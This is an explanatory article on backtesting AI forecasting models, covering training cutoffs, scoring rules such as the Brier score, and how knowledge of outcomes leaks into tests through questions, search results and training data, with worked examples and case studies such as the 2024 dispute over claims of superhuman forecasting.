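# Backtesting AI Forecasters and Advisors

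## What does it mean to backtest an AI forecaster?

Backtesting a forecasting method means applying it as if on an earlier date, then comparing its forecasts with what happened afterwards. An AI forecaster is a large language model, usually connected to a search tool, that reads a question about an event and returns a probability. Researchers have backtested such models since about 2022, alongside slower tests on questions nobody can answer yet.

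In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, for example, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight language models whether the first official estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the previous quarter. They told the models to answer as of July 1, 2026, as "someone standing at the information as-of date", using only what was public before then and ignoring prediction-market prices. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) published its first estimate of 0.4% on August 13, so the answer is No. That answer was already public when two of the models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, came out in September. The ONS has since raised the figure to 0.5% in its *GDP quarterly national accounts, UK* (2026), but only the first estimate counts under the question's rules.

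Whether such a test is fair depends on two dates. The first is the as-of date, here July 1. The forecaster may use only information that was public by then, which excludes the growth figure for the quarter that had ended the day before, because it had not yet been published. The second is the model's training cutoff. According to the developer, the training data contains nothing from after that date. The cutoff is April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, so neither model should have seen the answer in training.

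Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, consider a question clean if it resolves (is settled by the event) after the model's training cutoff. If it resolves between the as-of date and the cutoff, the model may recall the outcome, as it might when asked in 2026 whether some country would enter a recession by the end of 2023. Wang and colleagues are stricter and want the as-of date itself to follow the cutoff. This is sensible because a model with an April cutoff, asked to forecast as of January, has been trained on three months of news that no forecaster had in January, even if the event itself comes in August.

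The as-of date also sets how hard the question is. By mid-August, analysts expected growth of 0.4%, as Avcıoğlu (2026) reported in *UK economy expands 0.4% in Q2 as services offset stagnant production*. Anyone asked on August 12 could have used that consensus.

### Live tests, backtests and models with old training data

The most trustworthy test is to ask about events that have not happened yet, store the forecasts and score them as the questions resolve. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this the gold standard, because an outcome cannot leak before it exists. The best-known live benchmark is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Every two weeks it releases 1,000 questions from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and public datasets, and developers have 24 hours to return their models' answers. The sample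 is therefore large enough, although for half of the questions the model must forecast the joint outcomes of two others in the same set.

Live tests can take up to a decade to finish, because questions built from datasets have horizons from 7 days to 10 years. In the meantime, Karger and colleagues score unresolved market questions against the previous day's crowd forecast, which is either the combined probability of many human forecasters or the price on a prediction market. Until a question resolves, its score measures agreement with the crowd. Live tests also make it hard to compare systems released at different times, because each has answered different questions. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could not have entered a live test on July 1 because OpenAI had not released it.

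The main reason to backtest is that developers can find out the same day whether a change, such as a new prompt, helped. With questions that resolved after the cutoff, the score is available as soon as the model has answered, so a developer can compare two versions of a system on the same questions in one afternoon. Wang and colleagues' questions ran for a median of 62 days from the as-of date to the deadline, and a live test would require that wait for every round of changes.

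The developer gives up range, because usable questions can come only from the months between a model's cutoff and the present. *Backtesting with LLMs*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, puts typical cutoffs 6 to 12 months back and concludes that a backtest can cover a few months. Going back a year or more would mean using an older and much weaker model. FutureSearch acknowledges that its backtests do not cover the horizon of its own product, which forecasts company revenues five or more years ahead.

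Question sets also expire. Once developers train new models on text from after the as-of date, the old questions no longer test those models' foresight and are useful only for older models. *AutoCast++* (2023) left newer language models out of its comparison because their training data ran past the mid-2021 start of the test period.

A forecaster that does research needs a second safeguard, because today's web contains the answer. With open access to it, as *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) puts it, the task collapses from forecasting into retrieval. Testers have built several substitutes for the web of the past:

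- FutureSearch sends programs out while a question is still open and saves 10,000 to 20,000 pages for it. The forecaster later searches only those pages.
- *FutureSim* (2026) replays 88 days of news from an offline collection of 7.36 million articles, adding new ones as the simulated date advances.
- Wang and colleagues combine about 20 million news pages captured before the as-of date with live web search, in which another language model screens each page for later information. The screening for all their runs cost about $1,200.

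This work is one reason backtests tend to be small. Wang and colleagues' first release has 287 questions, all with the same as-of date, so a single shock to the world economy in July could have affected many of the answers at once. The result is also trustworthy only if the developer's stated cutoff is accurate and the screen on the search results works, and either can fail.

A third design moves the model's training cutoff instead of the questions. If developers trained a model only on text written before 2019, for example, testers could ask it about anything that has happened since. FutureSearch credits the AI researcher Owain Evans with proposing that a model with training data up to 2019 try to predict events such as Covid-19. Such a vintage model would let testers use years of questions, including forecasts made years ahead, without waiting for the outcomes. But someone has to train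 it and confirm the date of every document. It also differs from the model people want to use, and Zhang and Stadie object that a model retrained with a cutoff before every test question would be too outdated to stand in for the system under test. A vintage model's score can show what a training method achieves, but it doesn't measure how well GPT-6 Astra forecasts.

### From stock-picking rules to language models

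The term "backtest" comes from finance. FutureSearch gives the example of a rule under which a company is undervalued if its market value is less than ten times last year's earnings. To backtest the rule, an analyst uses historical data to list every company that met the condition at each date, then calculates what an investor would have earned by holding them. The rule contains no knowledge of the world, so the analyst doesn't need to remove any knowledge of later events before testing it. Human traders can't reliably say what they would have done in early 2016 without knowing the result of the Brexit vote, so investors judge them by the returns they go on to make.

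Language models fall between the two. They know a great deal about the world, as people do, but their knowledge stops at a date. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to make use of this. Its dataset, Autocast, held 6,707 questions from three public forecasting tournaments and more than 200 gigabytes of news articles sorted by publication date. A model could read only articles published before the time of its forecast, which Zou and colleagues called retrodiction. They took their test questions from the year after mid-2021. They pointed out that an earlier trial of GPT-3 on tournament questions had not filtered by date, so some of the answers would have been in GPT-3's training data.

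The best Autocast model got 65% of true-or-false questions right, compared with 92% for the human crowd and 50% for guessing. The human figure is hard to match because it uses the crowd's last forecast before each question closed, when most of the news was already available.

Two years later Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, gave the backtest much of its present form. They started with 48,754 questions from five platforms, discarded the vague, personal and little-traded ones, and kept 914 test questions that had opened after June 1, 2023, later than their models' knowledge cutoffs. They simulated forecasts on up to five successive dates for each question, using only news available by each date. Their system wrote search queries, ranked and summarised the articles, and averaged several forecasts. They chose its prompts and the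 number of articles by comparing scores on a separate set of 840 older questions. Such repeated tuning would be very slow in a live test.

The system scored 0.179 on the measure described below, where lower is better. The crowd scored 0.149, the best model without news scored 0.208, and a constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored 0.25. Those models are long out of date, but backtests still use questions from after the cutoff and a simulated date for the search.

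### Scoring a probability

A single forecast of 0.7 is neither right nor wrong, so testers need a rule that turns many probabilities and outcomes into one number. The usual rule is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

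Squaring the error rewards honesty, because a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting the probability it believes. Suppose the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecaster reports *f*. The expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which rearranges to (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero only when *f* equals *p*. If the true chance is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, hedging at 0.5 gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

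Accuracy, the measure behind Autocast's 65% and 92%, lacks this property. Accuracy counts only whether a forecast was on the right side of 0.5, so forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 get the same credit, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out.

Some benchmarks convert the Brier score into a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which always forecasting 0.5 scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.4 on Wang and colleagues' questions with full search, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.173.

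The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also strictly proper. Its values are negative, and closer to zero is better. The two rules differ mostly in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log score, event happens | Log score, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
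| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | −0.05 | −3.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |

The Brier penalty for a single forecast is at most 1, but the logarithmic penalty is infinite if a forecaster is certain and wrong. The log score therefore suits decisions in which overconfidence is ruinous, but it is easily distorted when testers record an outcome incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for one set of automatically resolved questions, and they show that with such errors a forecaster can score better by keeping its probabilities away from 0 and 1 than by reporting them truthfully.

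Calibration is a separate property. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 30% probability happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To measure this, testers sort forecasts into bins and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. Anyone who must weigh a probability against a cost needs calibrated forecasts, but calibration alone is very weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the events.

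Paleka and colleagues illustrate the point with a conclave of 100 cardinals and 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who knows nothing gives every cardinal 1%. One in a hundred is elected, so this useless forecast is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the five front-runners is elected, a rate of 20% rather than 10%, and none of the other 95 is, so this forecast is worse calibrated even though it is more useful. This is partly because the sample is so small, since five questions cannot produce a rate of 10%. Over many conclaves the informed forecaster might prove well calibrated too, but calibration would still not show which forecaster was more useful.

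The Brier score does separate them. The ignorant forecaster scores 0.0099 and the informed one about 0.0085. Murphy's 1973 decomposition, which *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* also uses, breaks the score into the unpredictability of the questions as a set, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for telling likely cases from unlikely ones. The first term is 0.0099 for both forecasters, and the other two are zero for the ignorant one. For the informed one, miscalibration adds about 0.0005 and picking out the front-runners subtracts 0.0019.

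But the Brier score has its own weakness, because it depends heavily on the mix of questions. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate *b* expects to score *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 on coin-flips and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 rare-event questions. A rare-event specialist predicts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the coin-flips, and averages 0.125. A coin-flip specialist has no insight into the rare events but cuts the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The coin-flip specialist looks clearly better, which would mislead somebody preparing for disasters. With 90 rare events and 10 coin-flips the order reverses, and the rare-event specialist averages 0.025 against about 0.058. The two score the same when rare events make up about two thirds of the questions.

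The share of Yes answers varies widely between real question sets. In an earlier trial with an as-of date in March 2026, Wang and colleagues built one set with 22% Yes answers and another with 63%. A forecaster who knew only each set's percentage and gave it as the forecast for every question would have a Brier Index of 58.4 on the first set and 51.7 on the second. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg et al., 2024) found that the models of the time tended to call most events unlikely, which improves scores on many datasets without reflecting any skill. The choice of questions also affects Halawi and colleagues' results. The crowd clearly beat their system on the full set, but on questions where the crowd's forecast lay between 0.3 and 0.7, the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240.

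A Brier score therefore means almost nothing without its question set, and forecasters should be compared on the same questions. Zhang and Stadie also score each forecast by its gain over the crowd, which is the crowd's squared error on that question minus the model's. If the crowd said 0.6, the model said 0.7 and the event happened, the gain is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. This removes much of the difference in difficulty between questions, provided that a crowd forecast from the right date exists. Wang and colleagues had such a forecast for 54 of their 287 questions.

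## How does knowledge of the outcome get into a backtest?

Temporal leakage occurs when information from after the as-of date reaches the forecaster. It can come through the choice of questions, the pages a search tool returns or the model's training. A leak usually makes the forecaster look better than it is, because the test then partly measures memory or reading comprehension. Most leaks come from ordinary shortcuts, such as collecting questions that have already resolved or trusting a search engine's date filter.

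### Questions that reveal their own answers

Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Testers in 2025 could use this question in a backtest because they know that she died in 2022. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, as Paleka and colleagues point out, so nobody could have confirmed a Yes by 2025. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can deduce that the answer is No without knowing anything about her health.

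When a question's deadline is distant, the same reasoning can reveal that the answer is Yes. Halawi and colleagues collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including ones such as whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. That question could not resolve to No until 2036, so it could have resolved by January 2024 only if the answer was Yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the set had resolved early in this way. In a set that Tao and colleagues published in 2025, at least 10% of the questions were trivial to answer for anyone who knew the resolution dates.

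The effect on an average score is probably small. If a model would otherwise have answered 0.5, getting 3.8% of the questions exactly right lowers its Brier score by about 0.01, a third of the gap between Halawi and colleagues' system and the crowd. Paleka and colleagues also have no proof that any model made the deduction, which would require it to know or guess roughly when the test was taking place.

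The remedy is to keep only questions for which the testers could by now have confirmed either answer. In practice, this means excluding any question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if it has already resolved. This leaves the testers with fewer questions, and they rarely have more than they need.

### Questions written from the news

Testers who run short of questions can have a language model write them from news articles published after the training cutoff, as Dai and colleagues did in 2025. One of their questions was whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this in October, so the question's existence is strong evidence that the answer is Yes. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset's questions are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they admit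 this is subjective.

Writing questions from news articles also leaves some questions out. If a company shuts down in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so no article that autumn prompts a question about its third-quarter revenue. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have faced that question, and the right answer would have been zero. A test built from the news will therefore contain too few questions about failures that journalists stopped covering.

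To measure how much such clues help, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the older questions in Dai and colleagues' set and tested it on the newer ones. The model predated all the events and had no articles, yet it got about 80% right. Their main text gives this figure for yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%, but their appendix gives it for questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%. Either way, the model must have picked up something in the wording. When they rebuilt the question-writing process with a newer model and better instructions, DeBERTa still got 55% of the four-option questions right. On questions that people had written for the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55% and 59% right.

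A partial remedy is to give each question a slightly altered twin with the opposite outcome. This stops a model from scoring well by always answering Yes, but the questions remain oddly specific. Fixed templates work better because they reveal much less. For example, *ForecastBench* asks whether a company's share price will be higher on a later date, and the wording doesn't depend on news about the company. But such questions cover a narrow range and resemble statistical forecasting more than judgment about events.

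### Later text in date-filtered search

Most backtests of forecasters that search the web have relied on a search engine's date filter or on the publication date listed on a page. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) did the first large audit of this practice in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries. They collected about 100 pages per question from Google and did the same with DuckDuckGo, setting both to return only pages from before the question opened.

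About a third of the pages contained later information. Much of it was harmless, so a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, rated each page from 0 (nothing relevant from after the as-of date) to 4 (the answer itself). The table shows the share of questions for which at least one page reached each level:

| Later information on at least one page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic, at least | 98.5% | 98.2% |
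| A weak hint, at least | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| A major clue, at least | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

These figures describe the worst page among about 100. A forecaster that opens ten pages will see fewer leaks, although a good one looks for the pages most relevant to the question. The ratings seem reasonably reliable. On 134 pages that people also rated, the model gave the same rating 76% of the time (counting 0 and 1 as the same), and most disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

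The simplest way for later text to get in is through an update to an older web page. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017, which its editors had updated through 2023. It also returned an unchanged 2016 article, but the website displayed a link next to it to a story about a launch in December 2023.

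Checking the date on a page does not reliably keep out later information. El Lahib and colleagues give an example from a question about whether another state would join NATO before 2024. They found a page that gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A page can also reveal the outcome by omission. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran from 1951 to 2025 lists no war, which makes it almost certain that there was none by 2024. A filter that looks for sentences stating the answer would miss this.

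Leakage was worse for older questions. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, presumably because older pages had more time to change.

El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks could improve forecasts. They chose 93 yes-or-no questions that had opened in 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's training cutoff, and for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.244 without any pages and 0.242 with an average of 74 leak-free pages. When it read only the pages with major clues or the answer, about five per question, its score improved to 0.108.

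That is close to a worst case. The questions all had a known leak, and the model read the leaky pages without the clean ones that would normally surround them. The same model judged the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times. The experiment shows that leaks can make a forecaster look much better than it is, but estimating how much they inflate a whole benchmark's score takes other methods.

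Deleting the affected pages helps, but it doesn't recover their original versions. Suppose a newspaper reported in June that a bill was sure to fail, then rewrote the article in July when the bill passed. A forecaster in June would have read the original and might have believed it. In the backtest, the filter removes the rewritten article, so the model never sees the misleading evidence. Paleka and colleagues warn that this filtering can make a forecaster look better than it is.

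Numerical data have a similar problem, because statistical offices and companies revise old figures. Enron drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many financial databases no longer report the original values. The ONS's revision of the UK growth figure is a milder case. A data tool that returns only observations dated up to a given day can still return revised values that nobody had seen on that day.

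### Old pages in today's order

Even if every page were exactly as it stood on the as-of date, the search engine would still rank the pages with today's algorithms. When Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after Covid-19 appeared. A search for "jan 6" restricted to before 2020 returned an article about how the Electoral College works, although few people connected that date with American politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "October 7" restricted to before 2022 returned results about conflict in the Middle East. A comparison search for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo, returned no mention of the battle.

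This kind of leakage can help a forecaster without revealing any later fact. In a comment that Paleka and colleagues cite, the writer Gwern Branwen gives the example of an Israeli attack on Iran. If the attack happens, earlier articles that predicted it gain readers and links, while articles that argued against it sink in the rankings or disappear. The top search results that a model reads then make the attack look more expected than it was at the time.

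Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect. Paleka and colleagues call their examples only strong hints. El Lahib and colleagues' ratings can't detect it, because a page with no text from after the as-of date gets a 0 regardless of why it ranked at the top of the search results. One remedy is to rank pages without a trained model, such as by how often the query's words appear in them and how rare those words are elsewhere. Another is to use a ranking model from before the as-of date. Both give worse results than a modern search engine, so the test would understate what the forecaster could do with good search. They also can't recover pages that have disappeared from the web.

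### What the model already knows

Even with search turned off, a model may know the outcome from its training. Developers publish a training cutoff mainly to warn users that the model may be unreliable about later events, but a backtest needs assurance that the model has learned nothing about them. The stated date may cover only the main stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Developers later refine the model with people's ratings of its answers, and those ratings can reflect newer information. Some companies, such as Mistral, publish no cutoff.

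Paleka and colleagues found a possible example of a model trained on data from after its stated cutoff, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. OpenAI gave the model's cutoff as October 2023. When the researchers asked it about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of one. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on November 15. The model may have guessed the date, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. The case still shows that asking a model what it knows is a poor test of its cutoff, because the answer can depend on what cutoff the model is told it has.

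The system prompt, the instructions that a company places before every conversation, can also contain later facts. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly stated that Donald Trump had taken office on January 20, 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Testers can avoid this by using the model without the app's instructions.

The safest rule is to treat the model's release date as its cutoff. Under that rule, the UK growth question can't be used to test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, although their stated cutoffs would allow it. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a few months' margin after the stated cutoff, but they note that developers are releasing models sooner after the cutoff, so the margin may soon extend to the release date. A cutoff that late leaves very few usable questions for a new model. FutureSearch says it has never seen later information enter a model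 through minor updates.

Training a model to forecast on resolved questions can also leak outcomes. If one question reveals who won an election, the model also learns who must have won the primaries. Paleka and colleagues consider sorting the training questions by date to prevent this, but a model trained that way practises only short-range forecasts, because it has always just learned the latest news.

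### The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

Several of these problems came up together in September 2024, when the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting system made from GPT-4o, a search tool and a long prompt. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system was 87.7% accurate on 177 past events from Metaculus, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. The paper argues that crowds of forecasters are generally superhuman, so a system as good as a crowd is too.

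The comparison depended on the model having only the information that the human forecasters had. To ensure this, Phan and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's stated cutoff of October 2023 and a date limit for the articles. Their main measure was accuracy rather than the Brier score. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a later review, the system's Brier score was 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952. The system beat the crowd, with a score of 0.0934, only after a statistical correction to its probabilities.

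Commenters on the web forum LessWrong objected at once to the announcement, *AI forecasting bots incoming*. Phan and colleagues had used the example of whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. In what he said was his first search, a commenter, Habryka, looked on Google for "Israel attack on Iran" with results limited to before October 2023. The first article was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 19, 2024. After reading the system's code, he added that it did check each page's stated modification date, though he doubted that such dates were reliable. Phan and colleagues also had a filter that discarded articles with obvious later information, according to Paleka and colleagues.

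The most direct evidence came from Danny Halawi, first author on the 2024 system described earlier. He ran the Center's code on 324 other questions, all opened after November 2023. The Center's system had a Brier score of 0.195, and the crowd's was 0.141. He also found that GPT-4o could identify Mike Johnson as Speaker of the House of Representatives. Johnson became Speaker at the end of October 2023, and one question in the Metaculus dataset was about that event.

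Halawi's result is good evidence that the system's claimed equality with the crowd did not hold for newer questions, although he published it informally and one commenter wanted independent verification before accepting it. He compared the system and the crowd on the same questions, and the gap of 0.054 between them was about as large as the gap between the system and a constant forecast of 0.5. He also kept the system's search method, so leaks through search could still have helped it. The result doesn't show how much of the original score came from leakage, because the new questions may have differed in other ways.

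Users also found simpler faults. One got a 35% chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030 and a 30% chance before 2040, but the same beliefs can't support both forecasts. Metaculus invited the team to enter a live tournament and offered to pay the running costs.

That same month, FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticised this paper and three others, including Halawi's own, for presenting their results misleadingly. FutureSearch disclosed that such a simple system would make much of the company's work obsolete if it were superhuman. Karger and colleagues, whose live benchmark also appeared that September, found that expert forecasters still outperformed the best language model.

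The dispute was about evidence from 2024, and newer models are far stronger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has since made a similar claim about the best human forecasters, based on live questions. The earlier claim was premature because it relied on a backtest with an unreliable cutoff and a search tool that leaked later information.

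### Saving the web in advance

The most thorough defence against altered pages is to save them before the event, as FutureSearch's programs do. Later edits, new sidebars and false dates can't affect the stored copies. The questions are also written before their answers are known, so news of the outcome can't shape them. The company's first set had about 150 questions and 1.5 million web addresses, and its second has 1,500 questions and about 15 million addresses.

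El Lahib and colleagues report that FutureSearch's published system used live Google search to order the results, then dropped any page that wasn't in the store. Today's rankings could therefore still affect which old pages the forecaster read first, a weakness FutureSearch acknowledges. The forecaster is also limited to saved pages, so the test can't credit a new system for following a line of research that the original programs missed. Testers can't build a store for a past date on which nobody was collecting pages. Snapshots also don't remove what the model learned in training.

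### Filtering in layers

Testers who want to use the open web can put several filters in a row. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, did this for a backtest on 400 *ForecastBench* questions from October and November 2025. His system had four layers:

- The search engine, Brave, returned only pages dated before the forecast.
- A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read each result and discarded those with later information.
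- Tools for share prices, Wikipedia pages and other data returned nothing from after the as-of date.
- The system blocked web addresses that appeared in a question or its resolution criteria, since the answer might be posted there.

Murphy then had a different model, Grok 4.1 Fast, recheck 2,272 search results from the October questions. It flagged 341 of them as containing leaks, of which Gemini had caught 320. The remaining 21 made up only 1.5% of the results that the forecaster read, but they appeared in the results for 14 of the 76 questions (18.4%) for which the system had searched the web. The share of questions matters more, because a single page is enough to give an answer away. Murphy didn't measure how much these pages changed the forecasts.

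The filter also removed 577 results that Grok had labeled clean, nearly 30% of the clean ones. For example, Gemini rejected a page about the usual weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025. Such mistakes deprive the forecaster of legitimate evidence and may make it look worse than it is, so filtering can bias a score in either direction. Grok also made mistakes, such as reporting a leak on a page about Ethiopia because of the date in a link's title. Nobody checked its verdicts by hand across the whole sample, so the true number of missed leaks could be higher or lower than 21.

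None of the four layers corrects the order in which Brave ranks old pages. Murphy also notes that limiting data by date doesn't guarantee that the figures are the ones first published. He chose models whose stated cutoffs came before the questions, to guard against leaks through training. For his main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cutoff was January 2025, leaving a margin of nine months. He also searched the models' written reasoning for later facts, but he acknowledges that finding none wouldn't prove a model didn't know them.

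### Replaying markets against a frozen archive

A third approach replaces web search with a dated archive. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) lets models search only an archive of about 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. The archive records when each was written, and the database returns only those written before the as-of date. This check doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. Edits made on Reddit today don't change the stored copy.

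The questions came from the prediction market Polymarket, and Ye and colleagues recorded each question's market price on the as-of date. They tested nine small and medium-sized open models, all from before the test period. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of them, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179 for Qwen3-32B. Search can therefore help even when it returns nothing from after the as-of date, although El Lahib and colleagues found no such benefit from clean web pages.

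Search helped most with sports and awards, which Reddit users discuss in factual detail beforehand. It hurt on entertainment, where nearly all the questions asked whether a song would be number one on the Billboard chart that week. Most songs never reach number one, and a model without search usually predicted No. With search, it found fans' enthusiasm and treated that as evidence for Yes.

Knowledge of the outcomes also entered *Hindcast* through the choice of questions. Ye and colleagues started with 3,427 markets that had resolved Yes or No. A language model that knew each result searched the archive for evidence on both sides, and they kept only markets for which it rated the evidence as strong, meaning explicit, specific and in favor of the side that turned out to be right. This tends to remove questions for which relevant Reddit posts were missing, vague or wrong, and a forecaster working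 in real time can't remove those. Some of the improvement from search probably reflects this selection.

They also balanced the outcomes. In the original pool, 83% of the answers were No, but the final 216 markets had 106 Yes and 110 No. This stops a model from doing well by always answering No, but it also penalises a model that has correctly learned how rarely such events happen. The scores can therefore be used to compare models under the same conditions, but they don't show how well any of them would do on Polymarket as a whole.

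A smaller concern is that the archive leaves out posts with a voting score below 5. Votes accumulate after a post appears, so posts that proved right may have had a better chance of being included.

Ye and colleagues argue that the test will remain valid for new models because new markets keep resolving. That works only if they also extend the archive, which ends on January 31, 2026. Otherwise a model with a later cutoff, such as GPT-6 Astra, would have been trained on news that the archive was supposed to withhold, even if its training data didn't include the result.

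## Can the effect of leakage on a score be measured or removed?

Testers can screen search results and discard questions that give away their own answers, but they can't remove an outcome that a model has already learned. If they want to use questions from before the training cutoff, they must either estimate how much the model's memory improved its score or stop the model from using that memory. Zhang and Stadie show that this improvement can't be estimated from the scores alone. It can be estimated with outside information, but so far only precisely enough to detect large effects. Attempts to stop models from using their memory have mostly failed.

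### Why the usual check fails

Testers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on questions that resolved after it. If the model did much better on the earlier questions, they conclude that it remembered some of the answers.

Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on questions whose outcomes the models should not have seen in training. For each of five leading models, they used only *ForecastBench* questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff. They split each model's questions at the median resolution date and compared its average gain over the crowd in the two halves. Four of the five models had a significantly larger gain in the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier scale, so an auditor would have flagged all four for leakage.

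Zhang and Stadie's explanation is that a model knows more about the world just after its cutoff than about the world a year later, much as someone who stopped reading the news in June would forecast July better than the following March. This knowledge is legitimate, but it produces the same pattern as leakage because both depend on the distance from the cutoff. The explanation assumes that the stated cutoffs are accurate. Zhang and Stadie scored all five models over the same months and found that the gaps shrank together, which they take as support for that assumption.

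Similar scores before and after the cutoff are also weak evidence that a model has no leakage. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, point out that a model with leakage can score the same on both sides if the later questions happen to be easier. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, add that a statistical test can easily miss a large difference when few questions come from after the cutoff.

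### Why more questions don't help

Zhang and Stadie turned the problem into a theorem. Let *m* be the average Brier loss that testers observe on questions of a given difficulty and distance from the cutoff. Let *m*₀ be the loss the same model would have had if it had used only legitimate knowledge, and let *L* be the reduction due to leakage. Then:

*m* = *m*₀ − *L*

After the cutoff, *L* is zero, so testers observe *m*₀ directly. Before the cutoff, they observe only the difference between *m*₀ and *L*. They want to find the inflation *B*, the average of *L* over the pre-cutoff questions.

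Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.18 on later ones. If leakage explains the whole gap, the model would have scored 0.18 on the earlier questions without it, and *B* is 0.06. If recency explains the whole gap, *B* is zero. If the earlier questions were harder, the model might have scored 0.22 on them without leakage, which would make *B* 0.10. The forecasts and outcomes are the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from them which is true. Asking ten times as many questions would only make the two scores more precise.

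By the theorem, *B* can take any value from 0 to the average of 1 − *m*, which is 0.88 in this example. The upper end is unrealistic because the model would have to be certain and wrong every time without leakage. If testers assume that the model without leakage would do no worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, the range narrows to between 0 and 0.13. That range still includes both the possibility that leakage had no effect and the possibility that the model has no skill without it.

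The result assumes only that leakage never increases the average loss and that it stops at the cutoff. Recency can take any form. Testers need information from outside the backtest to narrow the range further.

### How much a partial leak is worth

A model can benefit from an outcome that it remembers only faintly. To calculate the benefit, Zhang and Stadie treat the leak as a pull on the forecast. If *P*ₕ is the honest forecast, *Y* is the outcome (1 or 0) and *w* is the weight given to the leaked outcome, the model reports:

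*P* = (1 − *w*)*P*ₕ + *wY*

Subtracting *Y* from both sides gives *P* − *Y* = (1 − *w*)(*P*ₕ − *Y*), so the leak shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − *w*. If *b*₀ is the honest Brier loss, (*P*ₕ − *Y*)², the loss with the leak is (1 − *w*)²*b*₀. The inflation on that question is the difference between the two:

*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀ · *w*(2 − *w*)

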